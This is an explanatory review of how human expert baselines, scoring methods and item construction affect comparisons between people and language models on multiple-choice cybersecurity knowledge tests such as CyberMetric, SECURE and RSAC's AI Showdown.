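# Human expert baselines and question difficulty in cyber security knowledge tests for AI models

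## What a human baseline is and which cyber knowledge tests have one

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions about computer security fluently and often correctly. Security companies build them into products for analysts, and buyers and researchers want to measure the models' security knowledge. The cheapest way to do this is a multiple-choice test. A researcher collects hundreds or thousands of questions on encryption, network protocols, software flaws or security regulations, gives the model each question with its possible answers, and uses a program to count how often the model picks the correct answer.

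Test designers call a question with its answer options an item, and the option that counts as correct the key. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), a test that several later papers reuse, includes the question of which CIDR notation (a shorthand for the size of a network) matches the subnet mask 255.255.248.0. The key is /21. A model's score is its accuracy, the share of items on which it chose the key.

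The share of questions a model answers correctly is hard to interpret on its own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, tested 12 models on the 11,050 items in their CSEBenchmark. The best model scored 85.42%, and they concluded that models still lack part of what an expert knows. They treat 100% as the level expected of an expert, although a working expert might well miss some of the items too. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, call a lower success rate on knowledge tests, about 70%, "saturation", the point at which a test has little left to measure.

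A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same items that a model answers. In the cyber tests that have one, the people usually work closed-book, without search, notes or an AI assistant. The model should be tested under the same conditions, but it is not always. Tihanyi and colleagues suspect that internet access may explain why GPT-4o got some items on recent guidelines right, and they credit its built-in Python tool with some of the calculations.

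### Chance level and ceiling

Someone who knows nothing about security still gets some items right. Blind guessing yields 25% on average with four options and 50% with true/false statements, and this expected score is the chance level. A standard correction removes it. Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, hitting the key with probability c. The expected score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

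k = (s − c) / (1 − c), or in words (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 85% thus corresponds to knowing 80% of the answers on a four-option test and 70% on a true/false test. In *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), 14 human participants averaged 77% on one subset, MAET, and 68% on another, KCV, which asks whether a statement about a software vulnerability is true. With four options for MAET, correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 69% and 36%, which widens the gap from 9 points to 33.

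The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Many can rule out an option or two, and the corrected figure then overstates what they know outright. The correction doesn't change the order of test-takers on a single test, because it rescales every score in the same way. It is useful for comparing tests of different formats and for judging the size of the gap between scores.

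Scoring rules also change the score expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, run every arrangement five times, and give credit only if the model is right each time. Random guessing would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four arrangements right, even without the repeats. They also keep the best result from three prompt styles, which favors the model. Their 85.42% therefore can't be compared directly with the score of a person who takes the test once.

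A score far below chance usually has some cause other than lack of knowledge. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered only 4 questions correctly (5%) on an 80-question version of CyberMetric, where guessing would get about 20 right. Most likely, the scoring program could not read the format of its replies.

The ceiling, at the other end, is the range near 100% where scores no longer separate strong test-takers. Errors in the answer key can lower it slightly. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of their full set of 10,000 items still have defects. Answers can also go out of date. For example, the dominant web server was Apache in the paper's sources from 2015, but by 2024 it was Nginx.

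### What a baseline can be for

People's answers can do three different jobs, and the demands on the sample differ a great deal.

The easiest use of a human baseline is to show that the questions are answerable, meaning that a competent person who reads only the question reaches the official answer. One or two such people per question are enough, and how the researchers found them hardly matters. If nobody who knows the subject can reach the official answer, the question is probably faulty.

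Measuring how hard the items are takes more people, because difficulty is the share of a stated population that answers correctly. Tihanyi and colleagues kept answers from 28 people. When about half of a group that size gets an item right, the standard error of that share is roughly 9 percentage points. With five people, it is roughly 22 points. Samples this small can separate very easy items from very hard ones, but little else.

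The claim that models beat security experts has the strictest requirements for a human baseline because it concerns a whole profession. The people tested must resemble that profession, answer the same questions as the models under the same conditions, and make a fair effort. Existing studies mostly use convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach. Tihanyi and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers through their own social networks and through universities, research institutions and large consulting firms, and nine of them had no experience in security. How well the average score of such a group represents the profession depends on who the volunteers were and how they took the test.

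### Checking a test and sitting a test

Papers on these benchmarks often report many expert hours in the abstract, but those hours usually don't come from a human baseline. Tihanyi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions from standards, books and research papers. Experts then spent more than 200 hours finding wrong answer keys, questions with more than one correct answer, and questions that made no sense without the source document. The human score came only from 30 volunteers who answered an 80-question set, which took them 40 to 60 minutes each, or 20 to 30 hours in total.

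Validators can look things up and may see the proposed answer before they judge it. Their work makes a test more trustworthy, but it does not measure what they would score from memory.

CSEBenchmark is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write the items, asked annotators with security expertise to answer each one without the source text, and sent disagreements with the answer key to a senior expert. The work took 672 hours for 11,468 items, about three and a half minutes per item, and uncovered 384 wrong answer keys, 298 items with more than one correct option and 261 that lacked necessary context, among other faults. The cases in which the senior expert sided with the answer key would give the annotators' error rate, but Wang and colleagues used the disagreements to repair the test and compared the models with a perfect score.

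*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses the phrase "human expert baseline", but no people took the test. It sets the expert level at 80%, a typical pass mark for professional certificates such as Cisco's. A pass mark is the lowest score an exam board accepts, which may differ from what a typical expert scores. It also applies only to the exam it was set for. The questions in *CyberCertBench* come from websites where candidates share exam questions, and the paper notes that users tend to post the ones they find difficult or surprising. A competent professional might well score below 80% on a harder mix of questions.

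Several other tests appear in almost every survey of the field. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* (Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, 2024) summarises how researchers made SecQA, SecEval and WMDP-Cyber. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) does the same for SecEval, CTIBench and SecBench, and adds its own test, RedSage-Bench. Neither summary mentions human test-takers for these older tests, though a search of each original paper would be stronger evidence. A newer test, MITRE-QA, introduced in *MITRE-SAGE* (2026), has 3,000 question-answer pairs, which two of the paper's authors checked by hand.

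Fewer of these tests have been taken by people. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) had five undergraduates answer part of their test, CTFKnow. The students play capture-the-flag, a competition in which participants break into prepared systems to find a hidden string. People have also taken a vehicle security test linked to Auto-ISAC, the car industry's body for sharing security information, and the AI Showdown, a timed quiz from RSAC, which runs a large security conference.

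| Test | Items and where they come from | Did people sit it? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric (2024) | 10,000, with smaller sets of 80, 500 and 2,000; GPT-3.5 wrote them, experts checked | Yes: 30 volunteers, on the 80-item set only |
| SECURE (2024) | About 4,000, on attack techniques, software weaknesses and vulnerabilities | Yes: 7 PhD students and 7 professionals, on 75 items |
| CTFKnow (2025) | 3,992, half of them single-choice; language models wrote them from competition write-ups | Yes: 5 students, on 90 single-choice and 30 open-ended items |
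| Auto-ISAC test | Vehicle security | Yes |
| AI Showdown | Conference quiz | Yes |
| SecQA | 210; GPT-4, from a textbook | None mentioned by Keppler, Kunz and colleagues |
| SecEval | About 2,100; GPT-4, from textbooks, documentation and standards | None mentioned in either summary |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987; domain experts | None mentioned by Keppler, Kunz and colleagues |
| CTIBench | 2,500 multiple-choice items on threat intelligence, plus other tasks | None mentioned by Suryanto and colleagues |
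| SecBench | 44,823 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English, plus short answers | None mentioned by Suryanto and colleagues |
| CSEBenchmark (2025) | 11,050; GPT-4-turbo wrote them, annotators checked | Annotators answered items to check keys; the bar for models is 100% |
| CyberCertBench (2026) | 437, from exam-preparation websites | No; an assumed pass mark of 80% |
| RedSage-Bench (2026) | 30,000 multiple-choice items; language models wrote and screened them, people audited samples | None mentioned |
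| MITRE-QA (2026) | 3,000, from public security databases; two authors checked | None mentioned |

A test's size has little to do with whether it has a human score. Where people did take a test, they answered a small part of it: 80 of the 10,000 questions in CyberMetric and 75 of about 4,000 in SECURE.

### Where models stand, and what the ceiling does to a baseline

In 2024, Tihanyi and colleagues tested 25 models and human volunteers on the 80-item CyberMetric set. The models scored from 5% to 96.25%. Volunteers with security experience averaged 72.24%, in the middle of the models' scores and close to the 75% of Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta. The best volunteer scored 88.75%.

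By 2026, all 45 models that Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer ran on the same 80 items scored above the average experienced volunteer. The weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 83.8%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, scored 97.5%, with two items wrong. Beating the volunteers' average therefore no longer distinguishes a frontier system from a very small one. Of the 45 models, 38 beat the best volunteer, and 26 scored at least 95%. On their items about ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial plants, Llama 3.2 3B scored 37.7%.

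GPT-5 answered 78 of the 80 CyberMetric items correctly in this run, and GPT-3.5, the model family that wrote the items, answered 76 (95.0%). The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score is about 91% to 99%, so a two-item gap this close to the maximum does not reliably separate the models. On the Cisco items in the same study, GPT-3.5 scored 67.0% and GPT-5 scored 85.5%.

The human score has not changed since 2024, but model scores depend on how researchers run the test. Tihanyi and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, and a model's score could shift by 3 to 4 points between runs. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer removed the randomness and showed each model five worked examples first. Llama 2-70B scored 75% in the first paper and 86.2% in the second, so the same volunteers were about level with it in one and 14 points behind it in the other.

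Prior exposure to the questions is harder to rule out. The CyberMetric questions have been public since 2024, so later models may have seen them in training, whereas the volunteers answered them without preparation. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) train security models and test them on SECURE and other benchmarks. They note that benchmark questions often come from the same public records as the training text, and they filtered out training text that shared a run of 13 words with test items. Outsiders cannot check whether the makers of closed models do anything similar.

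On SECURE, Suryanto and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 92.4% on MAET, 92.7% on CWET (the subset on software weaknesses) and 88.7% on KCV, against human averages of 77%, 78% and 68%. After the correction for chance, its lead is largest on KCV, where it grows from 21 points to 41. The model's scores cover the full subsets, but the human averages come from the 75-item selection. Unless the selection is as hard as the rest, part of the gap may come from the choice of items.

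## Closed-book tests taken by recruited volunteers

In three studies, researchers gave volunteers and language models the same kind of multiple-choice security test and concluded that the models did better. Tihanyi and colleagues tested general security knowledge with the 80-item CyberMetric set. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues covered industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, in *SECURE*. Scarano, Mannella and colleagues (2025) covered cars in *Assessing LLMs models’ knowledge of automotive cyberthreats benchmarking autoISAC framework*. The scores support the conclusion when the strongest models of the time are compared with the average volunteer. They are much weaker evidence about seasoned professionals, because few took part, and those who did in CyberMetric scored well above everyone else.

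### Who the volunteers were

The CyberMetric volunteers filled in a Google Forms survey that also asked for their gender, age, education and years of experience. Of the 30 who finished, 19 reported experience in security and 11 reported none. Tihanyi and colleagues describe the 19 as highly skilled, though 10 of them had only one to five years' experience, and two of those 10 had no degree.

Tihanyi and colleagues take completion of all 80 items as a sign of serious effort, since a careless participant would have given up. That is plausible, but a long test also puts off busy people, and senior professionals are probably among the busiest. Without a count of the invitations sent, the share of people who declined is unknown.

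Seven PhD students and seven industry professionals answered the *SECURE* questions. The professionals worked in cybersecurity and threat intelligence, and the group's experience ranged from two to ten years. Bhusal and colleagues do not explain how they found the participants.

For the car security test, Scarano and colleagues approached industry experts and researchers, from PhD students to full professors, with competence in cars, cybersecurity "and/or" the resilience of hardware and software. A cybersecurity professor who had never worked on a vehicle would therefore qualify. Of the 17 participants, 12 held university positions and five came from industry, four of them junior, though Scarano and colleagues call the group well balanced between academia and industry.

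Only the CyberMetric volunteers were explicitly told to answer from memory. The other two studies don't report a time limit or a ban on search engines and AI assistants. Most participants may have answered unaided anyway, but the studies don't confirm it.

### Experience and the CyberMetric average

The published average for the 19 experienced volunteers, 72.24%, contains an arithmetic slip. Tihanyi and colleagues also print each person's score, and the mean of those 19 scores is 75.33%. Two people scored 58.75%, and leaving one of them out of the sum while still dividing by 19 gives exactly 72.24%. A deliberate exclusion is unlikely, because the paper's breakdown by degree includes both people. One is among the men with a master's degree, who average 77.08%, and the other is among the men with a bachelor's degree, who average 72.50%. Each average is correct only if that person is included.

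Correcting the human average from 72.24% to 75.33% made a difference in 2024. Of the 14 models in an earlier version of the CyberMetric paper, nine scored above the first figure but only seven scored above the second, because Mistral-7B and Llama 2-70B fell between the two. The correction matters less now, since all the models that Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer ran in 2026 scored above both figures.

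Grouping the same scores by years of experience shows how much the average hides.

| Experience in security | People | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 46.5% | 21.25–63.75% |
| 1–5 years | 10 | 69.75% | 53.75–87.5% |
| 5–10 years | 4 | 76.25% | 71.25–82.5% |
| Over 10 years | 5 | 85.75% | 82.5–88.75% |

The five people with over ten years' experience had similar scores, 16 points above the group with one to five years. The number of models that "beat experts" therefore depends on who counts as an expert. Of the 14 models in the earlier version, nine scored above the average of the least experienced practitioners, but only four scored above the veterans' average: GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B, Gemini-pro and GPT-3.5. The weakest model in 2026 scored 83.8%, which would fall just short of the veterans' average, but nearly all the others would exceed it.

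Experience may not be the only cause. Four of the five veterans had a PhD, compared with one of the ten people with one to five years of experience, and two people in that less experienced group scored as high as the veterans, at 87.5% and 86.25%. The sample is too small to separate the effect of years on the job from the effect of education or of liking tests. The breakdown by degree and gender is even weaker evidence, because three of its six groups of experienced volunteers contain only one person each.

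The 19 scores have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the mean, of about 10.7 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 80% for the average. The calculation treats the volunteers as a random sample of practitioners, but they were recruited through personal contacts. The interval therefore accounts for chance variation in a group of 19, but not for bias from recruitment. A sample with more veterans could easily have averaged over 80%, and one with more junior staff about 70%.

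The beginners' 46.5% is also well above the 25% expected from guessing. Tihanyi and colleagues attribute this to a good command of English, because the wording of some questions hints at the answer.

### Two participants who used GPT-3.5

Of the 11 people without any security experience, nine scored between 21.25% and 63.75%. The other two scored 87.5% and 83.75%, level with people who had spent a decade in the field. Tihanyi and colleagues compared the pair's wrong answers with those of GPT-3.5 and found that 92% were the same. Both later admitted that they had used the model, and the researchers removed them from the analysis.

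Wrong answers are better evidence of copying than right ones, because two people who know a subject will agree on most correct answers without any contact. If both guess wrong independently on a four-option question, they will pick the same wrong option about a third of the time. The true rate is higher when one wrong option is especially tempting, but 92% is far more than that could explain. The two made 23 mistakes between them. A few mismatches are to be expected even from someone who copies every answer, since GPT-3.5 scored between 85% and 90% in four runs of the test, so some of its answers must have differed between runs.

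Comparing a volunteer's mistakes with a model's works best when the model is weak and the volunteer's score is implausible. Someone who copied from GPT-4, which averaged 95.63%, would have made only three or four mistakes, too few for a convincing comparison. Nobody scored that high, so probably no volunteer copied GPT-4's answers throughout. However, an experienced practitioner who looked up ten difficult questions would have had an ordinary-looking score and few mistakes in common with any model.

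If the two excluded participants had been kept, the average for people without experience would have been 53.6% instead of 46.5%. Tihanyi and colleagues do include them when they report a median of 56 and a mean "accuracy" of 53.83 for all 30 participants. These figures are numbers of correct answers out of 80, or about 70% and 67%.

Undetected AI use by volunteers raises the human score toward the models' and makes the models' lead over unaided people look smaller than it is. This risk grows as AI assistants become more common. Scarano and colleagues mention no check for it in their 2025 car security study, but their results rule out large-scale copying, because 11 of the 17 respondents scored 72% or less, while the weakest model tested scored 80%.

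### One person's score against one model's

GPT-4o, the best model in CyberMetric, answered 77 of the 80 items correctly, and the best volunteer answered 71. If the 80 items are a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, the 95% intervals are about 90–99% for GPT-4o and 80–94% for the volunteer, so they overlap.

One test-taker may be better than the other even though their intervals overlap. The intervals are calculated as if the two had answered separate sets of questions, but both answered the same 80. Much of the uncertainty comes from whether those questions happened to be easy or hard, which affected both scores. A paired comparison removes this uncertainty by looking only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

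The volunteer made nine mistakes and GPT-4o made three. How much this difference means depends on how many questions both got wrong, and the published totals don't include that number. For the questions that only one of them got wrong, a sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if either were equally likely to have made each mistake.

| Items both got wrong | Only the volunteer wrong | Only GPT-4o wrong | Probability of so uneven a split by luck |
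|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 15% |

The result passes the usual 5% threshold only in the first case. Tihanyi and colleagues could fill in the right row from their answer sheets. With the full table of results for the 28 people and the models on all 80 items, they could also estimate how much each side's lead depends on a few unusual questions. Their paper gives each person's total, but it gives the spread of answers only for the five items that people found hardest.

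The comparison also picks the top scorer on each side after the results are known. High scores are partly luck, and the best score in a group more so than the others. Four other volunteers came within two items of the winner, with 70, 70, 69 and 69 correct answers, and a second test might well have put one of them first. The same applies to the best of 25 models, although less strongly when the leading model makes only three mistakes.

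The evidence for the claim about averages is better. GPT-4o's score of 77 out of 80 (96%) is far above the 70–80% interval for the experienced volunteers, and no plausible correction for who took part would close the gap. The five veterans came closer, averaging 85.75% with an interval of about 83% to 89%, which barely touches the lower end of GPT-4o's interval.

### Scores from different sets of items

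The human averages for SECURE come from 75 items in MAET (attack techniques), CWET and KCV, while the models answered all 2,036 questions in MAET and CWET and all 466 in KCV. Bhusal and colleagues compared the two sets of averages and concluded that language models "outperform human subjects on the three tasks".

| Part of SECURE | Human average, 75-item selection | Weakest of seven models, full set | Best of seven models, full set |
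|---|---|---|---|
| MAET | 77% | 77.9% (Mistral-7B) | 88.6% (ChatGPT-4) |
| CWET | 78% | 80.1% (Mistral-7B) | 90.4% (Llama3-70B) |
| KCV | 68% | 64.2% (Mistral-7B) | 87.6% (ChatGPT-4) |

This is wrong for Mistral-7B on KCV, where it scored almost four points below the human average. The seven models beat the human average in the other 20 comparisons, but some margins were very small, such as Mistral-7B's 0.9-point lead on attack techniques.

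The small leads are meaningless because the models were scored on the full sets and people on only 75 items. If each part contributed 25 items, a model that gets 78% of the full set right would typically score about eight points higher or lower on a random 25. Bhusal and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 75 items. The models had already answered the full sets, so the paper could have avoided the problem without further testing by averaging their results over the items that people saw.

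KCV is also a different kind of test from the other parts, because each model had the official record of the vulnerability in its prompt. Participants also had to analyze the record, and most of them called this part difficult. One false statement attributes a flaw in PyMySQL, a database library, to improper escaping of values in JSON, a text format that stores data as key-value pairs. According to the record, the flaw was in the escaping of keys. All seven models accepted the statement. An item like this tests careful reading under mild time pressure and boredom, and a person's score on it is weak evidence of how much they know about security.

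The PhD students averaged 77.3% and the professionals 72.2%. This gap is weak evidence that the test favors academic knowledge, although questions drawn from public catalogs of weaknesses and attack techniques may do so. Bhusal and colleagues publish no individual scores, but if scores varied about as much as among the experienced CyberMetric volunteers, two groups of seven drawn from the same population would often differ by five or six points. Master's and PhD students in computer security also checked the items before anyone took the test, and Bhusal and colleagues do not state whether any of them were among the seven PhD students tested.

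Participants also marked their confidence in each answer as high or low. The reported averages are 76% for MAET, 81% for CWET and 72% for KCV, within a few points of the accuracy on each part. If these figures are the shares of answers marked "high", the participants had a fair idea of how well they were doing, which is a useful skill for an analyst that accuracy alone doesn't measure.

SECURE has three more tasks, for which nobody collected human scores. In one, VOOD, the test-taker sees a statement about a new vulnerability without the vulnerability's record and should say that the statement can't be judged. ChatGPT-3.5 did so for 8.4% of the statements and Llama3-70B for 27.1%. Many practitioners would presumably have done better, since they would know that they had never heard of the vulnerability. People and models can therefore be compared only on the half of the benchmark that tests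 recall and reading.

When later researchers use a test, they can also associate its human score with questions the volunteers never answered. Tihanyi and colleagues ran five models on a 500-item version of CyberMetric, which no volunteers took, and all five scored 0.2 to 5.9 points lower than on the 80 items. They had expected a drop because the larger set includes several recent official recommendations. People would probably have lost points too. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) says the 2,000-item version indicates "professional-level" knowledge under closed-book conditions, but no group of professionals has a published score on those items to support that description.

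### Guessing and expertise in the car security test

The car security study has the lowest human average, with its 17 respondents scoring a mean of 64.7% and a standard deviation of 16.8 points. Its 25 items concern attacks in Auto-ISAC's threat matrix, which catalogs published break-ins to Teslas, BMWs and other vehicles. The five models that Scarano and colleagues tested averaged 91.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 got all 25 items right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24, DeepSeek-V3 23, GPT-4o 22 and GPT-4o-mini 20.

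Guessing accounts for a large part of these scores. Fifteen of the items are true/false and ten have four options, so a person who knows nothing can expect 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 correct answers, or 40%, which was also the lowest human score. Correcting for chance changes the human average to (64.7 − 40) / 60, or about 41%, and the models' average to 85%, so the gap grows from 26.5 points to 44. The best three respondents got 23 items right, which corresponds to knowing about 87% of the answers. Scarano and colleagues don't report scores separately for the two question types, so the calculation assumes that people knew the same share of each.

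With so few questions, luck also spreads the scores. If all 17 respondents had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would still have a standard deviation of almost 10 points. The observed 16.8 is clearly larger, so the respondents did differ in what they knew, but the ranking within the group is unreliable. The 95% interval for the group's average runs from about 56% to 73%. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is well above that, at about 87% to 100%, while GPT-4o-mini's, at about 61% to 91%, overlaps with the human one.

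The group had the least expertise in cars. Eight of the 17 rated their automotive expertise as low, four as medium, four as high and one as very high. Eight rated their cybersecurity expertise as very high and one as low. The average score therefore comes mostly from security researchers answering questions on a neighboring specialty, along with a few people who work in it. Calling all of them "domain experts" makes the result look stronger than it is.

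Automotive expertise might have mattered less than expected, however. Of the three respondents who got 23 items right, one was a senior industry expert with low automotive expertise but very high ratings in the other two fields. Another was an assistant professor with medium automotive expertise, and the third was a junior industry expert with under three years' experience and very high automotive expertise. Three people are too few to show a pattern, and Scarano and colleagues don't publish average scores by level of expertise. The average for the five respondents who rated themselves high or very high on cars would be the closest to an expert baseline in the study.

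All three top scorers matched DeepSeek-V3 and beat both GPT-4o models. The average of the five models is also a poor reference point because it depends on which models the researchers chose. Adding a sixth model as weak as GPT-4o-mini would have lowered it by almost two points.

Scarano and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, limited by its small number of questions and respondents. They plan a larger test with material from outside Auto-ISAC and a more carefully stratified sample of experts.

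### Models as writers and judges of the items

Language models wrote the questions in all three studies, with GPT-3.5 writing them for CyberMetric and GPT-4o for SECURE and the car security test. This could favor models over people in several ways that are hard to tell apart.

Closed-book tests may favor models over volunteers partly because of where the questions come from. Models wrote the questions from standards, vulnerability catalogs and published attack reports, which are probably also in the training text of most large models. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that their questions draw on vast amounts of material, and that a person can hardly get every detail right, whereas models have trained on much of it. To answer a question about which document recommends a certain kind of cryptography, it helps to have read the document, but a practitioner would look it up.

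Wording is harder to judge. A model that writes a question tends to make the correct answer sound like a textbook and to add wrong options that do not quite fit, and another model may recognize the pattern. One example in the car security study asks how an attacker could permanently change the software of a vehicle's control unit. GPT-4o's explanation of why option A is wrong discusses phishing, but option A reads "Unintended Vehicle Network Message". The reviewers had apparently replaced a wrong option that was too easy to rule out and left the old explanation in place. Scarano and colleagues report that they edited every question they kept and checked whether the wrong options were plausible.

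GPT-4o came fourth of five on this test, but it should have done unusually well if models had a special advantage on their own questions. Any advantage must come from something that models share, such as training on the same public text.

Reviewers' standards also differed widely between studies. Scarano and colleagues discarded 135 (84%) of the 160 questions that GPT-4o wrote because they were ambiguous or factually wrong. In *SECURE*, student annotators removed between 2.9% and 6.9% of the items in the three parts that people later answered, and corrected a few dozen more. CyberMetric kept 10,000 of about 11,000 questions. Part of the difference is deliberate, since Scarano and colleagues wanted realistic attack scenarios and ruled out general questions. But GPT-4o is unlikely to have written unusable questions 84% of the time about cars and only about 5% of the time about industrial control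 systems. The larger benchmarks probably still contain items that a stricter reviewer would have removed.

Such questions can lower experts' scores more than models'. A person who knows the exceptions to a rule sees two defensible options and has to guess which one the question writer intended. A model trained on the same sources the writer learned from may lean toward the writer's choice. None of these studies tested this directly. Doing so would require the same people and models to answer both human-written and model-written questions on the same topics.

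In CyberMetric, models also helped to check the answer keys before the test. Tihanyi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the 10,470 remaining questions. It agreed with the key on about 85% of them and marked about 1,620 as wrong. Human experts reviewed the marked questions, found many of them inaccurate or imprecise, and repaired or removed those. The revised version of the study used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral for this check. All three also took the 80-item test, and GPT-4o scored highest.

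If a key is wrong and GPT-4 disagrees with it, an expert reviews the question and corrects the key, and GPT-4 gains a point. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake that GPT-3.5 made when it wrote the question, nobody reviews it, so GPT-4 keeps a point it doesn't deserve and a person who knows better loses one. This procedure therefore finds only errors that had counted against GPT-4. The volunteers had no comparable way to challenge the key. On five of the 80 items, at most a quarter of them chose the official answer, and the keys stayed the same.

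The size of this effect is hard to estimate. GPT-4 scored 85% before the review, 94.30% on the 500-item version and 95.63% on the 80-item version. Most of the increase may be legitimate, since wrong answer keys had lowered its earlier score. The 80 items were also better protected than the rest, because a panel of experts with at least ten years' experience selected them by hand. The bias could hardly explain a 20-point lead over the average experienced volunteer, but the lead over the best one was only six items, so two or three doubtful keys could matter.

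### Other studies with a similar design

According to Scarano and colleagues, Garza, Hemberg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 on questions about MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and found that models could match or outperform non-expert participants in certain areas. This is consistent with the CyberMetric scores of 87.5% for GPT-3.5 and 46.5% for people without security experience, but it doesn't show how models compare with professionals.

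For CTFKnow, Ji and colleagues used even more automation than the builders of the three main tests. GPT-4 extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from 1,084 write-ups, in which players explain how they solved capture-the-flag challenges. Another model turned each piece into one single-choice and one open-ended question, and a third model checked the results before people verified them by hand. The five models Ji and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, did well on the single-choice questions but poorly on the open-ended ones, where they had to match the same knowledge to a concrete scenario without seeing any options. The options may therefore help models find the answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed much of this gap, but the finding is a reason to be careful with human comparisons based only on multiple-choice questions.

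*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 135 multiple-choice cryptography questions from university exams and public practice sets. Experts checked and rewrote every question, changing the numbers in calculations, rephrasing the text and shuffling the options so that a model could not simply recall it from training. Some questions have several correct answers, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. Three doctoral students in cryptography provided the human baseline. They had access to a textbook and spent an estimated 36 hours in total, or about five minutes per person per question.

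These conditions were much more favorable to people than those in CyberMetric, but the best models still scored higher. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, made three mistakes in 135 questions, scoring 97.8%. Model-written items therefore can't be the only reason models beat people on knowledge tests. The baseline is also narrower than the others. Three specialists can represent a small research field fairly well, but gaps in one person's knowledge heavily affect their average.

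AICrypto also includes 30 proof problems and 150 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the test-taker has to break a flawed encryption scheme. Out of a combined 300 points, the human experts scored 267.0 and the best of the 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 234.8. The models that led on multiple choice came close to the experts on proofs but fell far behind on the challenges. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks that require several steps of reasoning and analysis of a running program, which multiple-choice questions don't.

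## A timed quiz at a security conference

RSAC collected its human answers through a game at its 2025 conference, whereas volunteers in the closed-book studies worked through a long questionnaire. In the game, AI Showdown, a player picks one of 21 topics, such as anti-fraud or cloud security, and answers four-option questions against a clock. Players lose points for slow answers, and a leaderboard shows how they compare with each other. According to RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition*, 279 attendees submitted 2,439 answers. The test has 625 questions, and RSAC also gave it to 39 language models.

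The players got nearly 33% of their answers wrong, and the models did better in all 21 topics. Only three models had a higher failure rate than the players. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen that are tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The third, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama that Meta released in 2023, did worst, although RSAC had expected the smallest models to come last. Meta had not trained it to follow instructions, so some of its failures may reflect trouble with the answer format.

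RSAC has published few details beyond two blog posts. In the second, *Inside the AI Showdown Challenge by RSAC Labs*, Sanchez promises a research paper. RSAC's *Research Publications* lists what appears to be that paper, *Know-It-All?: A Human-Calibrated LLM Benchmark for Cybersecurity Knowledge*, with eight authors. The entry has no venue, date or link, and no copy seems to be publicly available. The blog posts don't give the time limit, the names of the other 36 models or the number of answers per topic.

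The two posts also differ slightly on the main result, the human average. Sanchez puts it at 70% correct, about three points higher than the other post does. She may have rounded, or her figure may include people who played online outside the conference. After correcting for guessing, the two averages correspond to knowing about 60% and 56% of the answers.

### How RSAC made the questions

Sanchez describes a pipeline in which language models wrote the questions and served as judges in other steps. In the last step, human experts removed "hallucinated" questions, in which a model had made something up. The team also sorted the questions by difficulty and complexity before turning them into a game.

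The order of these steps matters. If the judges dropped every question whose key they disagreed with, they would gain the same kind of advantage that GPT-4 had from checking the CyberMetric keys, but a larger one, because a question that a judge got wrong would disappear instead of going to a human reviewer. The human curators could still catch a wrong key, but a second defensible answer is harder to spot than an invented product or standard.

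Sanchez doesn't explain what the judges assessed. They may have rated only clarity or difficulty, in which case this problem would be much smaller. RSAC could check for this by reporting separate scores for the models that wrote or judged questions. If those models did no better than comparable models that had no part in making the test, the pipeline probably didn't favor them.

### Many players, few answers each

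RSAC calls AI Showdown the largest knowledge benchmarking study in cybersecurity and the largest human baseline in the field. The first claim is true only when counting questions that people have answered, since CyberMetric has 10,000 questions and CSEBenchmark has 11,050. AI Showdown does have the most human participants, but it collected only slightly more human answers than CyberMetric.

| Study | People counted | Questions per person | Human answers | Answers per question | Time |
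|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Showdown | 279 | about 9 | 2,439 | about 4 | Limit on each question, points lost for slow answers |
| CyberMetric | 28 | 80 | 2,240 | 28 | 40–60 minutes in total, no limit reported |
| SECURE | 14 | 75 | 1,050 | 14 | No limit reported |
| Car security test | 17 | 25 | 425 | 17 | No limit reported |
| AICrypto, multiple choice | 3 | 135 | 405 | 3 | About 5 minutes per question, with a textbook |

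Asking many people a few questions each is a good way to measure a group's average, because no single person has much influence on it. If all 2,439 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 33% failure rate would be about two percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider, perhaps three points, because answers from the same player or to the same question tend to be similar. It would be wider still if a few players had played many rounds.

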